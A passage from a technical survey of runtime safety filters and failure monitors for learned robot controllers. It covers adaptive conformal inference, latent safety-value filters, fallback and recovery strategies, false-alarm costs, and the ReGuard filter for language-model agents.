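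#### Making up for a missing sensor

Kim and colleagues found a partial remedy that needs the extra sensor only during training. They gave the wax model ordinary images but trained it to predict the infrared images too. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still couldn't observe the temperature, so it intervened earlier and less consistently than the filter with the infrared camera.

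In the rice experiment, conformal prediction set the risk threshold, with the aim of missing about 12% of spills. The camera-only filter had to reject any plan with a predicted failure probability of 2% or more, while the filter with a touch sensor could use a limit of 24%. Both spilled rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the camera-only filter allowed it in 18% of trials and the filter with the touch sensor in 60%. Calibration made the camera-only filter as safe as the other, but it had to reject most harmless pours because it couldn't distinguish them from dangerous ones.

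### Adjusting a limit from observed errors

After acting, a system can compare its prediction with what happened. Large errors show that the model is wrong even if the ensemble's predictions agree. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, uses this feedback to adjust an error limit while the system runs. Ordinary conformal prediction fixes the limit in advance and assumes that new data resemble the old.

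The engineer chooses a target miss rate α and a step size λ. At each step t, the method sets the limit q_t so that a share 1 − α_t of the past errors lies at or below it. It then observes the new error and updates

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the error exceeded the limit and 0 if it didn't.

With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, every miss lowers α_t by 0.04 and every other step raises it by 0.01. If α_t starts at 0.2, the limit starts at the 80th percentile of past errors. Two misses in a row then lower α_t to 0.12 and raise the limit to the 88th percentile. After five in a row, α_t reaches zero and the limit becomes infinite, so the next error can't exceed it. One miss cancels out four other steps, so in the long run about 20% of errors exceed the limit.

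This holds for any sequence of errors, even if the world keeps changing. After T steps, the average miss rate differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ)/(Tλ),

where α₁ is the starting value of α_t. With the settings above, this is 17/T. After 1,000 steps the miss rate must be between 18.3% and 21.7%, but after 100 steps it could be anywhere from 3% to 37%. A robot that makes 15 decisions a second takes 100 steps in less than seven seconds, so the guarantee is weak over the length of a typical emergency.

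#### Errors in the safety value

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the update to a latent Hamilton-Jacobi filter. Its method, ACoFi, predicts the safety value of an action, then recalculates it after the next image arrives. The score is how far the recalculated value falls below the prediction, or zero if it does not.

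Suppose the filter normally requires a value of at least 0.1, and recent scores give a limit q of 0.2. If we ignore discounting, ACoFi now requires at least 0.3. If the predictions become accurate again, q shrinks and the filter restricts the task policy less.

Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi against a fixed threshold in simulation. With random disturbances to a car's speed and steering, ACoFi reduced the average number of unsafe steps from 3.4 to 2.4 in runs of about 600 steps. On a harder driving task with movable obstacles, it reduced them from 140 to between 20 and 54 per 1,000 steps, depending on α. Both kinds of filter were very cautious on this task, and the car reached about one goal per run with either, compared with six without a filter.

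However, a step counted as unsafe if the learned value function rated it unsafe, not if the car hit something. Any error in that function therefore affects the results as well as the filter. The theorem has the same limitation, because it bounds how often the learned value falls below its predicted range.

ACoFi also failed to prevent a crash in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone. Its score stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up, because the recalculated value was no lower than the predicted one. Both values came from a function trained inside the wrong world model, so both could be wrong about the car even when they matched.

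The wall example shows why even a score above zero can be too small. The filter predicts that the car will move 0.1 m closer to the wall in 0.1 seconds, but the car moves 0.15 m closer, so the value d − 2 drops by 0.05 m more than predicted. ACoFi can measure only this 0.05 m difference from the step. The filter's true error is 1 m, because the car will need a wider turn later.

### Taking the worst value near the prediction

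Cao and Bansal measure the error in the latent state itself instead of the change in its safety value. At every step, their filter

1. encodes the new image and measures the distance between the resulting latent state and the one the model predicted;
2. uses adaptive conformal inference on these distances to set a radius, up to a fixed maximum;
3. predicts the next latent state under the task policy's action;
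4. searches for the lowest safety value within the radius around that prediction;
5. hands control to the fallback policy if this lowest value is at or below the safety threshold.

Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.5, the threshold is 0.15, and the value falls by 0.2 per unit of distance in the most dangerous direction. With a radius of 0.5, the lowest value is 0.4, so the action passes. If recent errors have raised the radius to 2, the lowest value is 0.1, so the fallback policy takes over.

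The filter starts with the maximum radius, since it has no recent errors to learn from. Cao and Bansal set the maximum by conformal prediction on whole recordings, much as Seo and colleagues set UNISafe's threshold. Without a maximum, the search could reach latent states that don't correspond to any possible scene.

In the slippery zone, the latent error rose sharply as soon as the car sped up. The radius grew, the lowest value fell, and the fallback policy steered the car away from the obstacle. The method is related to Fisac and colleagues' check of a quadrotor's disturbance bound against incoming measurements, but it needs no equations of motion.

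#### The simulated arm

A harder test used a simulated robot arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal first ran the test under the training conditions, where the world model made only its natural errors. Their filter had the fewest failures, and its success rate was comparable to that of the other filters. They then created a mismatch by changing the length of the model's time step or by giving the model camera images up to four steps old.

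Under these changes, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate but often left the task unfinished. It kept classifying the arm's state as unfamiliar, so the fallback policy repeatedly took over until the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi. It also left more runs unfinished than it had without the changes, partly because the task policy had not learned how to resume after an intervention.

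UNISafe was therefore too permissive with the car and too cautious with the arm. Ensemble disagreement failed to detect a real change in the car's simple task, but was often high in the arm's complicated one. Adjusting one threshold can't correct both mistakes, because lowering it would make the arm stall even more and raising it would make the car's filter even less sensitive.

#### The 480 hardware runs

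Cao and Bansal also used a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. For each of three conditions, they replayed 20 recorded throws that had missed the bin and 20 that had landed in it. They ran every recording with four filters (LatentSafe, UNISafe, ACoFi and their own), for a total of 480 runs.

- **Ordinary throws:** all four filters prevented a significant number of the misses.
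- **Sudden, forceful throws:** LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented very few. UNISafe and the new filter prevented many, since the violent motion was unfamiliar to the ensemble as well as badly predicted.
- **Camera images ten steps old:** the new filter still prevented many misses, and the best of the others prevented half as many. An old image looks perfectly ordinary, which may be why UNISafe responded so weakly.

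With the search for the lowest value, the whole filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the other filters but fast enough for the arm's 15 decisions a second. Like the UNISafe tests with the Jenga tower, the replays can't show whether the arm could recover and finish the job.

#### What the theorem covers

Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the latent error exceeds the radius. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of such steps in a new run is at most

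α + α_traj + 17/T

for the step size and target used in their experiments. Here α_cal is the share of runs that the maximum radius may fail to cover, and α_traj is the share of steps it may miss within a covered run.

On the real arm, α was 0.2 and the other two parameters were each 0.25. With these values, the theorem guarantees, with a probability of only 75%, that the error exceeds the radius in at most 45% of steps in a very long run. In a ten-second run of 150 steps, the limit is 56%. The real rate may be much lower.

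The bound also does not directly limit how often accidents happen. A robot can exceed the radius many times in open space without harm, or exceed it only once and drop something at that moment. Even if the radius always contained the true next state, the value function could still be wrong there, as it was by a metre in the wall example. The theorem assumes that the new run resembles the calibration recordings. This assumption may fail once the filter intervenes if those recordings contain no recoveries. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and without a formal safety guarantee.

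### Errors that appear too late or not at all

The filter predicts ahead to evaluate the next action, but it can widen its radius only after a prediction has failed. That was soon enough in the slippery zone because the car was still several steps from the obstacle when the error appeared. Old camera images are even easier to handle because they cause errors from the start of the run.

The braking car gets no such warning. While it coasts onto the wet patch at 10 m/s, it moves as it would on a dry road, so the prediction error is zero. Only braking reveals the difference, and by then the car is too close to the wall to stop. A large starting radius might make the car cautious enough, but that radius would come from the calibration recordings, not from anything the car observed about the patch.

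Missing information is even harder to handle. In the example of the cart that left the track, the latent prediction error was identical in both runs and never gave a warning. The machine needs another sensor, or an encoder that keeps the cart's position, because a better error monitor can't help in this case.

This kind of correction can also miss drifting rollouts. Berger and colleagues found that predictions from fresh images stayed accurate on familiar states, while 50-step rollouts from the same states accumulated large errors. A filter that checks only one step at a time could therefore measure small errors and keep using a bad long-range forecast. An engineer could save each 20-step forecast and compare it with what happens, but at ten steps per second the result would come two seconds after the decision it was meant to inform.

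## What the system does after a trigger fires

When a trigger fires, the system can stop, switch to a fallback policy, return to familiar states, or ask a person for help. Each response takes time and works only in some situations, so engineers have to design the trigger and the response together.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is often a sufficient response when a robot arm has not yet touched anything. *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) stops the arm half a second before its gripper would close if the monitor predicts that the grasp will fail. The object stays where it was, but the task is unfinished, and the monitor cannot complete it.

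Other machines can't stop so easily. A drone has to keep flying or find somewhere to land. If a car stops in fast traffic, another car may hit it from behind. A robot arm holding a load has to keep gripping it, and if the load is already slipping, holding still won't keep it from falling.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tests a recovery routine for a simulated arm. The arm freezes briefly, lowers and releases anything it is holding, pulls back, and then resumes its normal policy. The researchers saved the simulation's state at regular intervals and restarted failed runs from each saved point, with and without the routine. They counted a point as recoverable if the arm had an estimated chance of at least 50% of finishing the task from there. In the main test, 14 of 66 failed runs had a recoverable point without the routine, and 33 had one with it.

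The same routine made results worse when the experimenters added noise to the arm's movements. At one noise level, the number of failed runs with a recoverable point fell from 50 to 43 out of 51. At a higher level, it fell from 51 to 41 out of 87.

### Keeping a fallback available

Terminal sets and backup policies, described earlier, keep a safe continuation available, but they usually assume that the machine can still measure its state. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, deal with a machine whose camera-based perception may fail. Their method relies on a recovery set, a set of states in which a simple policy can keep the machine safe without the camera. For a delivery drone, these could be the states in which it has landed in a field. At each step, the planner

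1. makes a normal plan based on the camera's estimate of the drone's position;
2. makes a fallback plan that uses only the other sensors and ends in the recovery set;
3. checks that the fallback plan stays safe under any allowed wind and any ordinary camera error;
4. requires both plans to begin with the same action, and executes that action.

If the trigger fires at the next step, the drone has already taken the first action of a working fallback plan and can follow the rest.

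Suppose a drone can fly 6 m without its camera before its position becomes too uncertain, and it has to cross a road 10 m wide. For the first 6 m it can turn back, and from 4 m onwards it can reach the far side, so it always has somewhere to land. On a road 14 m wide, it could reach neither side from the middle 2 m, so the planner would not let it start crossing.

In one simulation by Sinha and colleagues, a drone slowed down near a road and crossed after its planner had found a fallback plan that reached the far side. A drone whose planner looked for a fallback only after the camera failed had to land on the road. In another simulation, the camera failed while the drone was coming in to land, and the safe fallback was to climb away.

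They also simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway. The network that estimated its position was trained only on images of clear mornings, so bad weather could make it fail. The fallback was to brake to a stop. They calibrated the trigger on 100 runs and tested it on 900. With a 10% limit on the risk, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where the fallback took over, the aircraft would have left the runway without it.

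The aircraft's trigger is reactive, since it scores only the images received so far. This works because the planner has already prepared the fallback. The guarantee holds only if the trigger fires no later than the first excessive camera error and the equations of motion are known. With a learned dynamics model, the fallback plan would also have to allow for the model's errors.

Choosing between fallbacks can take time too. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) presents AESOP, in which a fast detector flags an anomaly and a slower language model then determines whether it is harmless or selects where the drone should land. In one example, the language model took 1.5 seconds. AESOP keeps several landing areas within reach during this delay, and in the paper's tests the drone landed in the selected area every time.

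### Going back to familiar states

A robot can also return to a state where its model and policy are more reliable. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe two such systems. Rewind-IL moves the robot back towards a state it has already verified as safe, and B2FF picks a familiar future state as the goal. The fallback policy in UNISafe has a similar effect because it learns to avoid unfamiliar transitions.

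Moving the robot back does not undo what it has done to its surroundings, such as knocking over a tower of blocks.

Sometimes only the sensor data are unfamiliar, for example because of glare. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025), the agent rejects images that don't fit its world model's predictions and continues from those predictions until the images improve. This preserved performance under several kinds of image noise in simulated driving and navigation. The agent can safely do this only for a short time because prediction errors accumulate.

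### Asking a person for help

*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) uses a learned dynamics model to request help before a robot arm fails. The monitor simulates 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, and applies two tests to the predicted states. The first measures how far they are from the states in human demonstrations. The second uses a classifier to estimate the chance of failure. The classifier learned from the moments just before people intervened in earlier runs, so training it didn't require the robot to fail.

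Liu and colleagues tested the system on two simulated tasks and two tasks with a real arm, retraining it after each round of use. By the third round, the robot and its human helper together succeeded in 83–100% of attempts. ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method that triggers human intervention when several policies disagree or a learned risk estimate is high, reached 58–88% with a similar number of interventions.

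To account for human workload, the evaluation divides the success rate by 1 + H/T, where H is the number of human interventions and T is the number of time steps. A human-robot team that succeeds 95% of the time with H/T = 0.2 scores 0.79. One that succeeds 85% of the time with H/T = 0.05 scores 0.81, because its lower workload slightly outweighs its lower success rate. Liu and colleagues' method scored poorly in the first round, when a person had to watch the robot constantly, but improved later.

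The average gap between a predicted failure and the moment a person watching the robot intervened was 24 to 89 steps, depending on the task. This was smaller than with the other methods tested but much longer than the ten-step prediction, so many alarms did not closely match the person's judgement. The study did not measure how many seconds of warning the person received.

The study had only one operator per task. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) extends this approach to several tasks and five operators. Both studies are limited to slow tasks in which a person can easily correct a mistake remotely. In contrast, a car travelling at 10 m/s covers 20 m in the two seconds a person might need to take over.

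### How much earlier anticipatory triggers fire

Two parts of the monitor in *ReAP* can be compared directly on the same runs. One estimates the risk from the current camera image, and the other predicts the state after the robot's next actions and estimates the risk there. The table gives the average time of the first alarm in failed simulated runs, as a share of the run's length. A missed failure counts as 1.

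| Robot policy | Present state | Predicted state | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.450 | 0.406 | 0.326 |
| π₀ | 0.466 | 0.461 | 0.395 |
| π₀.₅ | 0.356 | 0.342 | 0.306 |
| Fast-WAM | 0.675 | 0.642 | 0.592 |

In a run of 100 seconds, the prediction would bring the average alarm forward by 0.5 to 4.4 seconds. These differences are about the size of the variation between training runs, and some of the gain may come from missing fewer failures. Using both signals brought the alarm forward by 5 to 12 seconds compared with using the present state alone. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that combining detectors can raise the number of false alarms, but the combined monitor's balanced accuracy fell in only one of the four settings, and only slightly. The prediction added about 14 milliseconds to each decision.

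ContactGuard shows a clearer benefit. Half a second before the gripper closed, Zheng and colleagues scored the risk of the same real grasps from the present state and from the state predicted for half a second after closing. A failed grasp received a higher risk score than a successful one 83–86% of the time with the present state and 90–97% of the time with the predicted state. Both scores came at the same moment, so the prediction made the alarm more accurate rather than earlier. In 200 live attempts, the monitor flagged 82 of 94 failures and 13 of 106 successes. Each check took about 22 milliseconds.

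*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares two signals from one world model on a two-armed robot that plugs in data-centre cables. The model was trained only on normal operation. Its uncertainty about the next state identified 95% of failed runs, and its prediction error identified 88%. Both signals correctly classified about 88% of normal runs. The test set contained only nine failures and seven normal runs, and a remote operator was steering the robot.

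In one example, the uncertainty rose sharply before the cable fell, while it still appeared to be in the robot's grip. The uncertainty also rose during harmless failed attempts to grab a cable. Ward and colleagues judged each run by its highest score, so an alarm after the cable had fallen still counted as a detection.

A monitor that uses a world model does not necessarily predict failures. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses one to check whether movements that a surgical robot has already made look normal. An early alarm can also be too late to help. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a monitor that kept learning after deployment gave early alarms in 48% of failed runs on one test suite, compared with 39% for a fixed monitor. An alarm counted as early if it came before the shortest successful run would have ended,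 even if the failure was already unavoidable.

### False alarms and the delay from filtering them

A monitor that checks 15 times a second makes 54,000 checks an hour. If 0.1% of them raise false alarms, that is 54 an hour.

False alarms often cluster, because a strange-looking image stays strange for several frames. If a false alarm has an 80% chance of continuing at each check, the average burst lasts five checks, so the robot stops about 11 times an hour.

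A persistence rule filters out short bursts of alarms. For example, the monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) raises an alarm only after its score has stayed above the threshold for three frames in a row. If false alarms were independent, this rule would reduce them from 54 an hour to one in about two years of continuous operation. But 64% of the bursts described above last at least three checks, so the robot still stops about seven times an hour. Ten such robots would send their operator 70 requests an hour, which would take 35 minutes to handle at 30 seconds each.

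Persistence also delays real alarms. At 15 checks a second, waiting for two more checks takes 0.13 seconds, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 1.3 m. This delay can matter, because the late alarms in Chahine and colleagues' crossing-traffic tests typically missed the deadline by less than 0.13 seconds. Liu and colleagues' failure test requires five alarms in the last ten steps. Even if the monitor correctly predicts a failure ten steps ahead, the fifth alarm comes four steps later, leaving six steps to respond.

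The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what the system does after an alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated this rate for a robot that stops, resets and starts again after every alarm. In one test, a correct alarm saved an average of 87 steps of a run that would have failed, equivalent to about 0.09 resets. A false alarm added the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, including the new attempt. The monitor therefore needed about 14 correct alarms to make up for each false one. Because 86% of runs succeeded anyway, it could raise false alarms in at most 1.0% of successful runs and still break even. The actual rate was 7.3%.

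In the two main tests, no monitor clearly did better than never intervening. When the same alarms started the recovery routine instead of a reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13. But every failure in these simulations was a robot running out of time. If a failure could injure someone, a much higher false-alarm rate would be worth accepting.

### Handing control back

After the response, the machine must determine when its normal controller may resume. If it uses the same threshold for stopping and restarting, it can switch back and forth when uncertainty is near that threshold. To prevent this, it could, for example, stop when uncertainty exceeds 0.5 but restart only after uncertainty has stayed below 0.3 for a second.

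For the normal policy to take over again successfully, uncertainty must be low and the policy must be able to cope with the state the fallback leaves the machine in. Cao and Bansal's simulated arm sometimes stalled because its normal policy couldn't cope with that state. Liu and colleagues retrain their policy on data that include the human corrections, which gives it examples of how to continue from such states.

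Fallback-safe MPC never hands control back after a trigger, so a single false alarm ends the task. AESOP can return to normal operation if its language model judges the anomaly harmless, but a wrong judgement would send the drone back into danger.

### Safety filters for language-model agents

Many filters for language models respond to danger by refusing to answer. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, point out that refusing is unsafe if the situation keeps developing without the agent. They built ReGuard, a small language model that estimates a safety value from a text description of the situation. If the agent's proposed action would make failure unavoidable, ReGuard replaces it with a safer one. It learned the value from outcomes in a simulator instead of judgements about text, using the same kind of discounted equation as the Hamilton-Jacobi filters.

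In the main test, language models steered a simulated car that moved at a fixed speed. When ReGuard chose every action, the car reached its goal in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A comparison policy given the car's exact state reached the goal in 85%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reached it in 40%.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to correct three other language models only when necessary, and it gave the highest success rate with all three. They compared it with a monitor that checked only whether the next action would cause an immediate crash. Adding a recovery policy to this monitor barely helped, because the monitor often fired too late for the car to steer away. The same policy had succeeded in 82% of runs when it controlled the car from the start. When the monitor could only refuse, it had the lowest failure rate, but only because each refusal ended the simulation before the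 car could crash.

ReGuard was too optimistic about its own ability to recover. Of the proposed actions after which its fallback would fail, it recognised only 56%.

Another test used a shopping agent that had to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout and could remove at most five items. Doing nothing would leave the cart over budget. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, compared with five for the model it was built from. GPT-4o, a much larger model, also succeeded with seven without special training.

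In a third test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a driver simulated by another language model. It reduced failures from 55% to 25% of runs with an ordinary driver, and from 68% to 57% with one that listened only to urgent warnings. The experimenters told ReGuard which way to steer, so this test measured whether it could persuade the driver, not find the safe action. Training ReGuard also requires a simulator that reliably shows the consequences of each action, and many tasks for software agents don't have one.
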